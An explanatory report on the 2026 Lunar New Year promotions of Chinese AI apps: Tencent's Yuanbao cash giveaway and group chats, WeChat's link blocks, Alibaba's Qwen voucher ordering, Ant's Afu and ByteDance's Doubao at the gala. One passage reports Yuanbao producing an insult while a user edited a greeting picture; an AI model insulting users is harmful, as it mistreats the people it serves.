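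Tencent was trying to catch up. At the same meeting, the company admitted that it had been the last of its rivals to enter AI, according to *WeChat Blocks Its Own "Brother's" Red Packets* (2026), by the Chinese media outlet Ciwei Gongshe. Wallstreetcn reported that Ma said AI was now Tencent's only significant area of investment. Tencent also began testing a group-chat feature in Yuanbao that day. It deliberately chose the 12th anniversary of WeChat's red packets, according to Debra Li's *Tencent tests AI social networking* (2026).

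### Draws, phrases and horse cards

The giveaway opened at midnight on 1 February. Users needed a recent version of Yuanbao, and those who had signed up in advance got extra draws. On the campaign's main page, they drew for random amounts of cash. Anyone could collect a basic red packet without doing anything else. Users got another draw each time someone claimed a packet through a link they had shared, up to a limit of 30, according to Ciwei Gongshe.

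The top prize was a "Little Horse Card" worth 10,000 yuan, named for the coming Year of the Horse. Tencent said someone revealed the first one 44 seconds after the campaign opened, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*. At least 16 people won a card that day, CGTN reported. On New Year's Eve Tencent released 100 new cards, and users claimed them all within eight hours.

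Those 100 cards cost 1 million yuan, a thousandth of the budget. Most people won very little. Even if Tencent had spent the whole billion on the draws, the average draw would have paid about 0.28 yuan, so a user who got 30 friends to claim packets could have expected roughly 8 yuan. The chance of a horse card presumably attracted people more. Claims came fastest at midnight, because people stayed up for the next day's packets.

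Users could also unlock packets by giving the assistant the right phrase or answer. The challenge varied by day and might be a word containing "horse", a line of poetry or a physics problem. Some people sang "Tao Ma Gan", a pop song about a herdsman's lasso pole, to their phones, and others shouted "giddy-up". Unlike a prize draw, this got people talking to the chatbot, but shouting "giddy-up" taught them little about what the app could do beyond understanding speech.

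A section called "Create" was closer to ordinary use of AI, with templates for making pictures and greetings. The favourite across all age groups was "Money Full Bag". Users under 20 made memes, while those in their thirties preferred a template for holiday posts on social media. Tencent calls these creations "tasks" in its report, which suggests people earned something for at least some of them.

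Yuanbao crashed for a time on 2 February, which Tencent blamed on a sudden surge in traffic. On New Year's Eve, a user in Xi'an was making a greeting picture with Yuanbao and had asked for several changes when the AI produced an insult, according to the technology news site DoNews. Tencent apologised, called it a model malfunction and said it had fixed the problem.

### A group chat with an AI member

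Ma said the new feature, Yuanbao Pai, had been a "top-secret project" until that day. Some English-language reports translate the name as "Yuanbao Party". Users create or join a group, called a *pai*, with the AI as a participant. Members can ask the AI to summarise the conversation, turn a photo into a sticker, or remind everyone to exercise or read and track who has done so. They can also watch films or listen to music together. Ma described the feature as a shared social space as well as a chat (Cheng, 2026, *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition*).

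Pai was meant to keep people using Yuanbao after they had collected their money. Most AI assistants talk to one person at a time, and it is easier for one person to switch to a competitor than for a group of friends. Users' friends were already on Tencent's WeChat and its older messaging service, QQ, and Pai let users send invitations to both.

Debra Li expected a public release only after the holiday, but by 2 February Pai had its own button at the bottom of Yuanbao's screen. Ma Jinnan (2026), in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations*, found it stiff and confusing. It looked like a WeChat group, and nothing told new users why they should use it instead of one. Users could watch the NBA All-Star games in Pai from 14 to 16 February, and Tencent planned more red packets for people who chatted there on the fifth day of the Lunar New Year. In March Tencent released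 a desktop version and let users add OpenClaw, an AI agent from outside the company, to their groups.

### Why WeChat blocked its own sibling

Links reading "XX sent you a cash red envelope" flooded WeChat from the first morning. They appeared in work, neighbourhood and family groups, Ma Jinnan reported, and some groups expelled members for posting them. Other people set up "mutual-aid groups" to exchange links without annoying their relatives. Yuanbao had long ranked between fifth and tenth among free apps in Apple's Chinese App Store, but it rose to first and stayed there for four days. Doubao, which had led for months, had fallen to fifth by 4 February.

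At 10:26 that morning, WeChat announced that it had restricted Yuanbao's links. It said that it had received complaints, and that the campaign was inducing people to share links frequently in group chats and harassing other users. Anyone who tapped a link saw a warning that the page contained content inducing people to share or follow, and had to copy the address into a browser to continue. *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026) reports that this was also the first day users could withdraw their winnings.

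WeChat cited a rule in its "External Link Content Management Specifications" that forbids "induced sharing", which means rewarding users for passing a link on. It had tightened these rules in October 2019. TechNode (2019) reported a ban on links that require users to get clicks from their contacts, and Graziani (2019), in *An in-depth look at WeChat's new rules on incentivized sharing*, listed a ban on rewards for downloading apps. Yuanbao was giving people a draw for every contact who claimed a packet, so the campaign appears to have broken the rules.

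On 2 February the Shanghai news site The Paper published what it described as an internal Tencent letter defending the giveaway, which Ciwei Gongshe treats as unconfirmed. The letter argued that the giveaway was "fundamentally different" from the malicious marketing WeChat opposed, because users could receive a basic packet with no conditions. The basic packet did come without conditions, but people were sharing the links for the extra draws. The letter called its judgment preliminary and promised to listen to users, which left WeChat room to change course two days later.

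WeChat and Yuanbao belong to separate business groups within Tencent, and WeChat had more to lose. Other companies have wanted for years to advertise through WeChat users' friendships, and WeChat would have found it difficult to refuse them if it had made an exception for Yuanbao. WeChat's public relations director wrote that WeChat treated everyone equally, and attached a meme captioned "When I go crazy, I'll even hit myself."

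Yuanbao replied within about 15 minutes that it was urgently changing how sharing worked. It replaced the links with passwords. The sender now posted text that friends had to copy from WeChat, and they then had to open Yuanbao themselves to claim the packet. Yuanbao could still reward sharing this way, but some friends would not bother with the extra step.

WeChat blocked Baidu's red packet links on the same day it blocked Yuanbao's, according to DoNews. It blocked Qwen's links under the same rules on 6 February, when Alibaba launched its own giveaway, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). People who tapped the Qwen links saw a message about content that induces or misleads users into downloading, according to Tiger Brokers' *Alibaba's Qwen Service Disrupted, Stock Falls Over 3%*. Qwen switched to text codes that users could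 copy and paste, but WeChat later stopped people copying them from chats, according to Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28, Expands to Hema and Tmall*. Tencent said it applied the rules equally to similar promotions.

Even if WeChat applied the same rule to everyone, the timing favoured Tencent over Alibaba. Yuanbao's links spread for more than three days before WeChat blocked them, long enough to take the app to the top of the App Store, whereas WeChat blocked Qwen's on the first day. Baidu also benefited from the delay, as its links had circulated for nine days. Because Tencent had already punished its own app, it could much more easily answer a charge of favouritism when it blocked Alibaba's. There is no evidence that Tencent planned this. It is also unclear whether WeChat stopped people copying Yuanbao's passwords as it did Qwen's, which would be a better test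 of equal treatment than the original block.

### What Tencent counted

Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign. Tencent's totals show no sign of this, but they combine the days before and after 4 February. Each daily average below is the total divided by the 16 days that Tencent's report covers.

| What Tencent counted | Total | Average per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draws on the main page | Over 3.6 billion | 225 million |
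| AI creations | Over 1 billion | 63 million |
| Claims from shared red packets | Over 210 million | 13 million |
| Packets unlocked with a phrase or answer | Over 64 million | 4 million |
| Surprise packets handed out in Yuanbao Pai | Over 11 million | 0.7 million |

More than 34 million people claimed packets that others had shared, about six each on average. In Yuanbao Pai, the app's group chats, 47 per cent of participants came from third-tier cities and smaller places, close to the 49 per cent for the whole giveaway.

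On 18 February Tencent announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users, according to KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs*. Its number of monthly users had more than tripled since September. The daily figure matches AICPB.com's estimate, which makes it easier to believe.

The number of AI creations is the hardest of these results to interpret. Yuanbao had about 50 million users on its best days, so reaching a billion would have required each of them to make more than one creation every day. Perhaps nearly everyone did, but it seems more likely that a smaller number of people made a great many, either because they enjoyed it or because it earned them draws. Tencent did not report how many people were involved.

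### Would they have come without the money?

Most of the criticism came when the campaign was two or three days old, so it consists of predictions. The critics expected people who came for the cash to leave when it ran out. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* described the giveaway as a defensive move by a company afraid that people would turn to Doubao or Qwen for things they did in its social apps. It argued that cash could win people's attention for a while, but that they would stay only if the assistants could get things done.

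Ma Jinnan objected mainly to Yuanbao Pai. Subsidies work well for taxis and takeaways because each customer can switch alone. A family can move its chat only if everyone switches, and it already has a group on WeChat. Ma also doubted that people wanted an AI in the conversation. Friends making small talk don't need a correct answer, and colleagues in a busy work group may not welcome an AI posting summaries.

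Tencent's figures partly support this argument. Pai handed out 11 million packets, compared with billions of draws on the main page, so the feature meant to hold people together was a small part of what they did. In May, according to DoNews, WeChat began letting users forward a group's messages to Yuanbao for a summary. This gave people one of Pai's main functions in their existing groups, much as Ma Jinnan had recommended in arguing that Tencent should build its AI into WeChat.

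Sun (2026), in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway ...*, thought model quality would decide everything. Sun wrote that a user might win 200 yuan in Yuanbao but would still turn to a better chatbot to write difficult code or analyse a 500-page business plan. Microsoft once had a similar distribution advantage because Internet Explorer came with Windows, but people still left it for Google's faster Chrome. Sun thought the money spent on red packets should have gone into making the model smarter.

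This is probably right about programmers and analysts, but they were not the people Tencent most needed to reach. Someone who has never used a chatbot and wants a New Year greeting may not notice which model is best at code. Sun also ranks Yuanbao behind DeepSeek, although Yuanbao had offered DeepSeek's model since early 2025 and grew tenfold after adding it. That growth suggests that a good model attracts users, but it also shows that Tencent could offer one without having built it.

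Tencent's best evidence that users wanted more than cash was the billion creations, since people who came only for the cash draws had no need to make so many pictures unless the pictures earned them more draws. Tencent also updated the product 159 times in 21 days, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Yuanbao App Achieves 50 Million Daily and 114 Million Monthly Active Users*. A person close to the company, quoted by Ciwei Gongshe, said staff had discussed the holiday campaign many times and agreed to judge it by its long-term results.

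Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, partly agreed with the critics about the model itself. Yao had told an internal meeting that the company had serious problems with how it evaluated Hunyuan, its own family of models, and had urged the team not to work only for leaderboard scores. The day before WeChat's block, Yao said publicly that Tencent was strongest in consumer products and would look for ways to make its models more valuable to users.

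Tencent was still giving away money for almost all of the period covered by the totals it published on 17 and 18 February, so those totals could not answer the critics' main point. QuestMobile put Yuanbao at 57.35 million monthly users in March, half of what Tencent had announced in February, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent unveils new AI model to close gap with rivals* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reported that Tencent's president said in November that the app had not achieved the success the company first expected, and that the company had cut spending on it substantially.

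## How did Alibaba's vouchers produce 200 million orders through Qwen?

Alibaba gave Qwen users 25-yuan vouchers, enough for a milk tea, to spend on orders placed through the chatbot. Users placed nearly 200 million orders between 6 and 23 February 2026. Over 130 million people tried shopping by AI, but this is weak evidence that they wanted to shop that way. Daily orders fell by about two thirds after the first six days, while the vouchers were still available, and the average shopper ordered only once or twice.

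### Why Alibaba paid for purchases

Alibaba announced its 3 billion yuan "Spring Festival Treat Plan" on 2 February, which TechNode described as the company's largest holiday campaign ever. The plan covered much of Alibaba's consumer business, including the online marketplace Taobao, the travel site Fliggy, the ticket seller Damai, the grocery chain Freshippo (Hema in Chinese) and Alipay. According to Caixin Global (2026), the company wanted to attract new users and get people into the habit of shopping with AI. In Yicai's *Alibaba Launches USD420 Million Chinese New Year Campaign to Push AI App*, a member of the Qwen team complained that most AI assistants were "still in the stage of simply chatting with users". Zheng Sishou, a product owner at Qwen, said in Xinhua's *AI unlocks new vitality for 2026 Chinese Spring Festival consumption* (2026) that the aim was for people to rely on AI for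 their daily needs and stop switching between apps.

It was also unclear how a chatbot would make money. Oman Observer's *China's AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), a Reuters commentary, quotes a Tencent executive's warning that it was very hard to get users in China to pay for such services. Lin (2026), in *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*, suggests that Alibaba might eventually take a commission or service fee on orders placed through Qwen. That would only work if people were willing to let a chatbot buy things for them, and Alibaba's vouchers paid them to try it.

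Qwen users got free goods only if they ordered them through the AI ordering system, according to CCPIT's *Billions invested to integrate AI into daily life* (2026). Alibaba's campaign therefore resembled WeChat's red packets more than Tencent's cash giveaway did. But WeChat's users had also gained a new way to pay, while Qwen's users could already order the same milk tea through Taobao or Meituan and could go back to doing so the next day.

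### One milk tea, from request to delivery

Alibaba opened Qwen's ordering functions for public testing on 15 January (Alibaba, 2026). At the launch event Wu Jia, the vice president in charge of the app, asked Qwen to order 40 cups of milk tea from a local chain. Qwen placed the order and paid, and the tea arrived shortly afterwards.

An ordinary holiday order went like this:

1. The user downloaded or updated Qwen and received the 25-yuan voucher. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted it, including the chains Heytea and Luckin.
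2. The user typed or said something like "I want to order a milk tea."
3. Qwen suggested drinks from nearby shops. If the user had an Alipay account, Qwen already knew where they were and where to send the order.
4. The user picked a drink and told Qwen how they liked it.
5. Qwen sent the order to Taobao Flash Sale for delivery and applied any available discounts. With the voucher, a drink could cost as little as 0.01 yuan.
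6. The user confirmed the payment with one tap, and Alipay took the money without the user leaving the chat.
7. The shop made the tea and a courier delivered it.

The AI agent handled the middle steps in this list. It had to understand the request, find suitable drinks, ask about anything missing and then call the other services in the right order. According to *Alibaba’s Qwen App Launches AI Shopping With Full Ecosystem Integration* (Sun, 2026), the system splits a request into smaller tasks, chooses a tool for each, runs them in sequence and reports back. Alibaba first had to adapt each of its apps so that the AI could operate it.

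Qwen could buy a tea, not just recommend one, because the services it needed already existed. Taobao Flash Sale had the shops, menus and delivery network, and Alipay had the payment accounts. In January, Alipay and its partners had also launched a shared protocol for purchases by AI agents. Alipay (2026) reported that Qwen was the first platform to adopt it, connecting the chatbot to the delivery and payment services.

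eHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026), published by the government of Alibaba's home city, reported that a purchase took two or three turns of conversation, less than half the usual number of steps in an ordinary app. That is a real convenience, although a small one for anybody who already knows which tea they want.

Qwen could not yet handle all shopping this way. In January users could ask it about a limited range of goods on Taobao, but had to go to Taobao to buy them. Alibaba later integrated Taobao and its sister marketplace Tmall into Qwen (Alibaba, *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026). In June Alibaba let outside companies run branded agents inside the app. The first included KFC, Luckin and the drinks chain Mixue (Wu, *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents*, 2026).

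### The first day

Alibaba began with a limited release of 50,000 vouchers at midnight on 6 February. It meant them to last until 6 am, but users claimed them all in eight minutes, Wu Jia said in Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia*. People were still ordering at one and two in the morning, and the team worked through the night.

After the full launch, users placed 5 million orders within five hours and 10 million within nine, according to Caixin Global. That averages about 300 orders a second. Wu Jia put the day's total at 15 million, compared with the company's forecast of 1 million.

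Demand overloaded the app. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in several parts of China were temporarily unable to open the campaign page, and that an Alibaba official said the company was "urgently adding resources". Alibaba pleaded with bargain-hunters to ease the load on the app, and Lin reports that it paused parts of the promotion. WeChat blocked Qwen's links the same day.

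The shops had trouble too. The 15 million orders averaged only 50 for each of the 300,000 shops, but they were evidently concentrated at the popular ones. Delivery drivers queued outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou, and Heytea was among the chains with delays. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) mentions videos and online reports of chaos in takeaway shops.

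Wu Jia later called the campaign a large-scale "AI stress test", but on the first day it mostly tested servers, shops and couriers. The reported failures were pages that would not load and drinks that came late, so we can infer little from them about how well Qwen understood what people wanted.

Many people who opened Qwen on 6 February did not take part in the giveaway. QuestMobile, whose user counts for Qwen are much higher than AICPB.com's, estimated that the app had 58.5 million users that day, of whom about 14.8 million took part. This fits Alibaba's figure of 15 million orders, at roughly one order per participant. The other 44 million may have tried and failed to get in, looked around and left, or used Qwen for something else.

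### Counting the orders

Alibaba released its totals in stages, and newspapers and banks repeated them with different end dates. Every figure below is a running total from 6 February, except for the first day's orders.

| Up to | What Alibaba counted | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Orders | 15 million | Deep News |
| 11 February | Orders | Over 120 million | Wang |
| 17 February | People who shopped through Qwen | Over 130 million | Caixin Global |
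| 17 February | "Qwen, help me" requests | Over 5 billion | Caixin Global |
| 23 February | Orders | Nearly 200 million | Wallstreetcn |
| 23 February | Buyers aged 60 and over | Over 4 million | Wallstreetcn |

The 120 million figure comes from Wang (2026), on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. Alibaba (2026) repeated the total of nearly 200 million orders in its 19 March results. Deep News' *Alibaba's AI Assistant Qwen Processes Over 130 Million Orders During Spring Festival* cites the bank Jefferies for a total of 130 million orders, but that is probably the number of shoppers.

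Orders averaged 20 million a day from 6 to 11 February, then fell to fewer than 7 million a day over the next twelve days, for a total of 80 million in that period. The first round of vouchers ended on 12 February, and the second, which began the next day, also offered cash red packets of up to 2,888 yuan. Some shops and couriers would also have stopped work for the holiday. Even so, far fewer people were placing orders while Alibaba was still paying for them.

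Few shoppers can have ordered often. Nearly 200 million orders among more than 130 million shoppers is about one and a half each over eighteen days. If all of them completed a purchase, at least 46 per cent bought only once, because everyone else ordered at least twice.

People ordered 55.2 million cups of milk tea, 35.2 million of fruit tea and 11.4 million of coffee, according to Wallstreetcn. Even if each of these 102 million cups was a separate order, nearly half of the 200 million orders were for other things, including more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs. The voucher also covered groceries, so orders for free eggs are no better evidence of interest in AI than orders for free drinks.

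Alibaba extended the vouchers' expiry date from 23 to 28 February and then to 3 March, which helped keep people opening the app after the holiday.

Alibaba also released a new model, Qwen3.5, on 16 February, the day of the gala. A news report carried by LexisNexis quotes the company describing the model as "built for the agentic AI era". Qwen3.5 cannot have powered most of the 200 million orders, although eHangzhou credits it with the surge. Users had placed over 120 million orders by 11 February, five days before the release, and Wang reported at the time that the app ran on the older Qwen3. The new model may have improved the service later in the holiday, but people were ordering much less by then.

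### Did Qwen reach new kinds of shoppers?

Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, according to Wang, which suggests that the campaign was popular well beyond the big cities. But Alibaba did not say what share of Taobao Flash Sale's orders normally comes from these places. If it is also about half, Qwen was reaching the same customers as Alibaba's existing apps.

Reports have mixed up two figures for older buyers. Wang wrote that about 1.56 million people aged 60 and over made their first online purchase of any kind through Qwen by 11 February. The later figure of 4 million covers all Qwen buyers of that age, most of whom may have shopped online for years. Deep News' report on Jefferies describes these 4 million as first-time buyers through AI, which is believable because the function was a month old.

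Alibaba may not be able to tell whether 1.56 million people started shopping online because they could talk to an app. It can see whether an account has bought anything on its own services, but probably not whether the owner has shopped at JD.com or through a daughter's account. A grandchild could also have placed the order on a grandparent's account to get another free tea. If the 1.56 million were new to online shopping, the campaign persuaded people whom ordinary shopping apps had not.

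About four million of Qwen's 130 million shoppers were older people. That is about 3 per cent, less than the age group's 5.1 per cent share of generative AI users in CNNIC's survey. The vouchers seem to have appealed mainly to people who were already comfortable with apps.

### The health app Afu

Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate and the owner of Alipay, promoted a different AI app, Ant Afu, over the same holiday. The app, called AQ in the company's English announcements, answers health questions, analyses photographs of skin and explains medical reports. On 11 and 12 February, new users who registered and completed a health conversation received 16.8 yuan through Alipay, according to *Ant's cash giveaways, JD's product sales, Ping An Good Doctor's night watch* (活报告IPO, 2026). Like Alibaba, Ant paid people to use its app for its main purpose, though it required only one conversation.

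Caixin Global reported that by 17 February Afu was first among free iPhone apps in China, ahead of Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen. A week later it was fourth, according to Tiger Brokers. Ant Group (2026) announced that the app's total users had passed 100 million during the holiday, and that 52 per cent of those who joined between 9 and 21 February were in third-tier cities or smaller places. It said young people had gone home and introduced the app to their families, as the AI companies had hoped they would at Lunar New Year.

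The Asset's *Ant Group’s AI healthcare manager AQ hits 100 million users* (2025) had already reported 100 million users in July 2025. The February announcement of 100 million refers to the standalone app, so the earlier figure probably included people who used the service inside Alipay. Both figures count everyone who has ever used the product, so they do not show how many people the holiday brought in or how many were still using Afu a month later.

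### Did people want AI shopping or free tea?

Analysts disagreed about what the orders meant. Jefferies took them as a sign that users were coming to trust Qwen. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences quoted by CCPIT, called the campaign a "behavioral experiment" that cut the cost of trying AI to almost nothing and got people used to it. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under China's industry ministry, replied that the real question was whether people would still order drinks through AI without a discount.

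The campaign had no comparison group because the free drink was available only through Qwen. The order count therefore doesn't distinguish people who liked ordering by AI from people who merely put up with it. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, was in the second group. "I tried it and got a milk tea," Li told Michigan Public. "After that, I didn't use it again." Alibaba could have let people spend the same voucher in either Qwen or Taobao Flash Sale and counted how many chose the chatbot.

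Travel bookings are better evidence of demand, because the standard 25-yuan voucher barely changes their price. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) reported that AI-generated orders on Fliggy rose more than eightfold from their pre-holiday level, and that the air tickets cost over 700 yuan on average. The voucher would have covered less than 4 per cent of such a ticket, so some people were willing to spend their own money through an AI. Fliggy gave only the rate of growth, so the number of these people is unknown. Bookings also rise before any Lunar New Year, and the AI service was so new that a small number of customers could have produced an eightfold rise. The same caveats apply to the 372-fold rise in film ticket orders that KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers* reported.

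Wu Jia's preferred evidence that people were forming a habit was how often they said "Qwen, help me". They had made more than 5 billion such requests by 17 February, or about 38 per shopper, which is three a day. If each purchase took two or three requests, the orders explain only a small part of the total. The rest could be people asking Qwen for help with other things, which would support Wu Jia's view. But it is unclear what Alibaba counted as a request, so the rest could also include repeated attempts to reach an overloaded app, or taps on a campaign button.

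However, users were soon spending less time in Qwen than before the campaign. QuestMobile figures, cited in Morgan Stanley research that Wallstreetcn summarised, show that the average user spent 6.3 minutes a day in the app before the campaign. This rose to 7 minutes in the week of the launch, then fell to 5 minutes the following week and 3 minutes in the week of 16 to 22 February. Morgan Stanley concluded that people were mostly collecting and spending vouchers, and Longport's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* contrasts these "coupon transactions" with genuine use.

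The fall can be read more favourably in two ways. First, the newcomers may have brought the average down while earlier users carried on as before. Qwen had averaged 17 million weekly users since the start of the year and had 127 million in that last week. If the original 17 million had still spent 6.3 minutes a day and everyone else about 2.5, the overall average would have been 3. This probably explains much of the decline, but it also means that the newcomers hardly used the app. Yuanbao added users at an even faster rate, but its time per user fell by only about 32 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Qwen. However, Yuanbao's prize draws gave people a reason to stay longer.

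The other is that a good shopping agent should be quick, so a short visit can mean the app worked well. But this is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because most of Qwen's users that week ordered nothing and still spent little time in the app. At the average pace for 12 to 23 February, users would have placed about 47 million orders in seven days, so at least three in five of the 127 million people who opened the app bought nothing. This calculation is approximate because it combines Alibaba's order figures with QuestMobile's user figures.

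Walmart's experience in the United States also gives some reason for doubt. Lin cites a Wired report that shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase of Walmart products directly inside ChatGPT than when they had to click through to Walmart's own site. Lin points out that people often want to compare options, combine several items or think again before paying. Buying a milk tea requires almost none of this, so Alibaba would not learn much from 100 million free drinks about whether people would buy a sofa through Qwen.

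Payment figures are the best evidence of demand after the vouchers ended. Alipay's AI Pay, which handles purchases made through AI agents, processed over 120 million transactions in the week of 5 to 11 February, almost certainly most of them Qwen orders. By 26 May its total since launch was 300 million, according to FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* (2026). That leaves at most 180 million transactions over the next three and a half months, or about 1.7 million a day, a tenth of the daily rate during the week of free-tea vouchers.

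## How did ByteDance get Doubao its holiday audience?

ByteDance was the last of the four companies to start giving money away, on 13 February 2026, yet Doubao drew the largest audience. The app began with far more users than its rivals, and the hosts of the Spring Festival Gala told viewers to open it. Most people who reported winning money from Doubao got less than 10 yuan, while Alibaba was handing out 25-yuan vouchers.

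### The deal with the gala

China Media Group, the state broadcaster that includes CCTV, announced on 28 December 2025 that ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, Volcano Engine, would be the gala's exclusive AI cloud partner. Zhang and Xing (2025), in *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner for China's 2026 Spring Festival*, reported that it would supply AI models and computing for the programmes, live video streams and online interaction with viewers. That interaction would take place in Doubao.

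ByteDance had worked on galas before. According to KrASIA, Douyin held the partnership in 2019 and 2021. Its 2019 role must have been different, since Baidu was the exclusive red packet partner that year. In 2021, Volcano Engine's systems handled 70.3 billion red packet interactions on Douyin.

The deal also made sense for Volcano Engine's own business, which sells other companies access to Doubao's AI models. A ByteDance employee told GMT8 Press, in *ByteDance shows off its ChatGPT in the spring node* (2026), that the company wanted to create a collective memory of AI and show that the technology served many industries. But viewers saw much more of the app than of Volcano Engine, the official partner, as Caixin Global's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

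During the gala, hosts repeatedly encouraged viewers to open Doubao and make a New Year greeting or a festive profile picture, according to Cheng's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*. Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* reported that on-screen cues invited people to look up lyrics and ask about the performances. These prompts gave viewers something to do immediately, as WeChat's phone-shaking did in 2015, whereas an ordinary advertisement leaves them to act later, if at all.

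ByteDance's AI also made part of the show. About a month before the broadcast, the directors asked Volcano Engine to animate an ink painting of horses in the style of the modern master Xu Beihong. ByteDance was only about 30 per cent of the way through training Seedance 2.0, the video model it wanted to use, and had little ink-wash material to train it on. The engineers first made keyframes, still images that fix how a scene looks at chosen moments, and built the movement around them. In the busiest weeks they produced many versions, sometimes 100 or more. They then enlarged the finished video because the model's output was far below the broadcast's 8K resolution. AI also generated the scenery in another number, which the hosts told viewers only afterwards.

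### Red packets, robots and rice cookers

ByteDance was under pressure from Alibaba when it announced its giveaway on 10 February. QuestMobile's figures in Reuters' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026) put Alibaba's Qwen just 23 million daily users behind Doubao on 6 February, and Qwen gained another 15 million the next day. On the day of the announcement, Qwen was first on Apple's chart of free apps in China, with Doubao second and Yuanbao sixth, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026).

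The first phase opened in the Doubao app at 8 pm on 13 February, according to GMT8 Press. Users could turn a photo into a New Year portrait, design a card, make a video or send a greeting in a celebrity's voice. They could also enter a draw for cash and withdraw whatever they won.

The top prize was 8,888 yuan, but most people reported winning between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, and 1.66 and 1.88 yuan were common amounts, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. Six and eight are lucky numbers in China. A few people posted screenshots of 66.6 or 88.8 yuan. The typical packet may have been smaller than these reports suggest, because people are more likely to post a big win than a small one.

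The second phase was three rounds of prize draws during the gala on 16 February. Viewers opened a "lucky bag" in the app for a chance to win cash or one of more than 100,000 technology prizes. Deep News' *Doubao Enters Spring Festival AI Red Packet Competition* (2026) lists Unitree robots, DJI drones, Bambu Lab 3D printers, projectors, rice cookers, and the use, but not ownership, of an electric Audi and an electric Mercedes-Benz. Based on QuestMobile's user count, about one in 1,400 people would have won a technology prize if everyone who opened Doubao that day had entered.

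The prizes also advertised ByteDance's business. GMT8 Press reported that their makers were customers for the Doubao model. The Unitree robots and the assistants in the cars, for example, used it to talk.

It is unclear how much people had to use the AI to take part. GMT8 Press wrote in its report on the gala that viewers had to generate a picture or some text before they could receive anything, but its earlier summary of the rules mentions only tapping on the campaign page. If tapping was enough, the greetings and portraits are better evidence that people liked making them.

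### New Year's Eve in numbers

On 17 February, Doubao's official account announced that the app had handled 1.9 billion AI interactions. Users had made more than 50 million profile pictures and over 100 million greetings.

Reports differ on the period these figures cover. Pan and Goh of Reuters attribute the 1.9 billion to the show, as does the lawyer Barbara Li in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Nikkei Asia and Cheng give it as the total for the whole day. The difference matters because tens of millions of people used Doubao on any ordinary day, so a daily total would include use unrelated to the show, such as homework questions and small talk.

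QuestMobile estimates that 144.5 million people opened the app that day, so 1.9 billion interactions would average about 13 per person. Greetings and profile pictures made up about 8 per cent of the total, if each took one interaction. The rest could be ordinary questions or repeat requests from people who disliked their first picture. The total is well below the 11 billion shakes WeChat counted during the 2015 gala, but a shake requires almost no computing.

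The busiest minute came at 9:46 pm, after a host had started the second round of interaction. Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in that minute. A model reads a request as tokens, which are small units of text or other data, and then writes its answer one token at a time, with many calculations for each. If an average request and its answer totaled 1,000 tokens, the models would have handled about 63 million requests in that minute.

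Delivering a red packet takes much less computing than generating an AI image, since the system only has to check an entry, decide on an amount and record it. A Volcano Engine executive estimated that one red packet request takes less than a ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a trillion operations per second), while an AI image takes about ten TOPS. Cheng's article puts the difference at millions of times, but the executive's figures only support a ratio of more than 100,000. Even at that lower ratio, the 50 million profile pictures would have needed about 70 times as much computing as all of Douyin's red packet interactions in 2021. The comparison is rough, partly because TOPS measures a computer's speed, not an amount of work.

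ByteDance could not do much of this work in advance, because each person wanted a picture of their own face or a greeting for a particular relative. It also could not easily spread the work over the evening, because the hosts told everyone to start at once, so it needed enough chips free in that minute. But it had seven weeks' notice of the date and presumably knew from the rehearsals roughly when the hosts would speak. Cheng mentions no outages during the gala like those that Qwen and Yuanbao had suffered early in their campaigns.

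The peak was also less exceptional than it sounds. Zhang and Xing reported in December that Doubao's models were already processing an average of 63 trillion tokens a day, or about 44 billion a minute. If both figures cover all users and business customers, the busiest minute of the gala was only about 45 per cent above December's average. If the gala figure covers only the consumer app, the extra load was much larger, because business customers' use came on top of it.

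China Daily reported in April that Doubao's daily token use had doubled in three months. If it doubled from December's level, ordinary use would average about 88 billion tokens a minute, well above the New Year's Eve peak.

### New models in the same week

ByteDance released three AI models in the days before the gala. The video model Seedance 2.0 came out on 12 February, and the language model Doubao 2.0 and the image model Seedream 5.0 Lite had followed by the 14th. Reuters suggested that ByteDance timed Doubao 2.0 to prevent a repeat of DeepSeek's success over the 2025 holiday.

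Seedance got the most attention. It makes video clips of up to 15 seconds with matching sound, and users can combine written instructions with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) reports that the model had trouble keeping several characters consistent and rendering text accurately, and sometimes distorted sound. The model still went viral in China, and Elon Musk praised it on X. Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July and makes clips of up to 30 seconds, according to ByteDance.

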